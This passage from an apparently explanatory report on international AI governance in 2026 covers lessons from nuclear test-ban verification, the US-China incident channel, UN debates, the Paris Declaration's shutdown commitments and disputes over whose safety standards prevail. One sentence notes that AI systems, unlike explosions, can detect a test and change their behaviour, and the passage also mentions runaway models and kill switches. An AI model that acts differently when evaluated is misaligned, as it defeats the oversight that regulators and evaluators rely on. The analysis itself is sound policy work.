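People who favour starting from company practice can accept nearly all of this. They may say that shared tests will not make rival governments agree, but that governments which decide to agree for other reasons will need a way to check the agreement, and may need it quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans for controlling nuclear weapons were seriously considered only between about 1944 and 1951. If a frightening AI incident creates a similar opening, governments will not have ten years to develop verification methods. Hatz reports that Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, thinks the problems for AI may be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and experts prepare the methods in advance.

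The ban on nuclear test explosions is a good example of verification work starting before states negotiated a treaty. In 1976, during the Cold War, governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could exchange seismic data to detect underground tests. The group ran three large international trials. When negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, much of the monitoring system had already been designed, and governments opened the treaty for signature in 1996.

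Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, it has still not come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and have detected every North Korean nuclear test, but the technical work behind them could not make governments accept a legal duty they did not want. AI companies' safety tests might likewise give the world better warning of dangerous models without giving anyone the power to stop them.

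Seismologists also had an easier task than people who test AI systems, since an explosion cannot detect a sensor and change its behaviour. Earthquake monitoring did not help anyone build a bomb, whereas safety work may speed up AI development. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which investment in safety can increase total risk because rivals respond by deploying immature systems sooner. Shared tests could have this effect if governments treated a pass as permission to race.

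It would make sense for international agreements to begin with dangers that no government wants. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should seek narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. A test for biological weapons risk from a company's framework might be useful here, because both sides would want an accurate result. It would be less useful for an agreement on how fast to develop AI, because each side would gain by cheating on the test.

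### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In the official accounts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue".

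Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that an American executive order of 29 September defines "super intelligence" to cover the same things as "artificial intelligence". Under that definition, the term can no longer mark a threshold for stricter checks. MIRI's draft treaty, which bans superintelligence, would have to use another term or define its own very carefully.

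Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement. Such a spoken promise may still matter, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

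The incident channel is more promising, partly because a hotline requires no inspection and gives away no advantage. It could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway model for an attack. It is also the only place where company practice would fit directly into relations between the two powers. In the test incidents of July and August, the companies knew about the break-ins before any government did, so a government can warn its rival promptly only if developers first report to it.

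On 21 September, leaders from twenty countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, issued a joint statement with the president of the European Commission, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Heads of government were now proposing to use capability thresholds, as company frameworks already did. But neither the United States nor China signed, and the institution would respond to a crossed threshold by calling a meeting, whereas a company's own framework at least promises to hold the model back.

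Two days later the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

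The governments at the Security Council meeting disagreed much more than their guests did. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that France wanted countries to write common rules within the United Nations, while Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls. China called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a binding resolution, and at least two of them took positions that leave little room for one.

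Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Declaration, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. That is a stronger commitment than the White House accord contains, and it covers internal models that a test before release would miss. But nobody is responsible for checking that the mechanisms exist or work. The signatories also committed to sharing information about serious incidents and to early warning systems, building on existing reporting arrangements, but left open whether they needed a new mechanism for cooperation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

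In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI. Participants in an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. In June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Neither group offers inspections, and the discussion's participants worried that the two would harden the division between blocs.

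Guterres set the most ambitious timetable. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the United States to take part. Guterres also said that no single approach would suit every country, and that comparable evaluations and common terms would help countries work together (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). Such a framework could be ready in a year because it would resemble the IAEA's safety standards, whereas the NPT took about three years to negotiate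 even after the superpowers wanted it.

### Why anyone else would accept American companies' standards

China objected to rules written by a few countries long before the 2026 proposals. At a Security Council meeting in July 2023, its ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back other countries' technology, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'*. OpenAI's plan for technical standards fits that description fairly well, since it would build on the safety institutes of ten countries but not China's. In September, Russia insisted that the dialogue be between governments and by consensus, which would also rule out a draft by companies.

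Chinese officials could worry that an American body could preserve the US lead in computing power if it decided which models were safe enough to sell or which countries could buy chips. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A limit on the size of training runs would have the opposite effect because it would bind the United States first. China might therefore find a strict treaty easier to accept than mild American standards, while American companies might prefer the mild standards.

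Countries may find it easier to agree on what the tests cover than on who owns them. Participants in the same discussion said that Chinese AI law already uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in international safety reports, though they disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. In July a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Each side could contribute the tests it cared about most, and a model would have to pass both sets. Neither country would then have to trust the other's judgement of what was dangerous, although both would still need to verify that the tests had been run on the right model.

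Poorer countries have different reasons to hesitate. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. According to allAfrica, 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before. A government that has never had the chance to test a frontier model can hardly judge whether an American company has set its threshold in the right place.

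To deal with a similar imbalance, the NPT promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Many members think the nuclear powers have not kept their promises, which is a reason for others to want firmer terms next time. The Bridgetown participants asked for shared regional pools of computing power, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for building countries' capacity in AI. The leading countries would give up far less by agreeing to these than by limiting their own models.

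Local testing would also improve the standards, because red-teamers who work only in English miss failures in other languages. In a brief, the UN's scientific panel found that AI models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants protection that does not depend on a treaty. Asked at the summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it "has to be a condition of the sale". Larger customers could probably insist on such a term, and a group of small countries might do so together. The switch would let Barbados stop using a dangerous model, but others could still use that model against Barbados.
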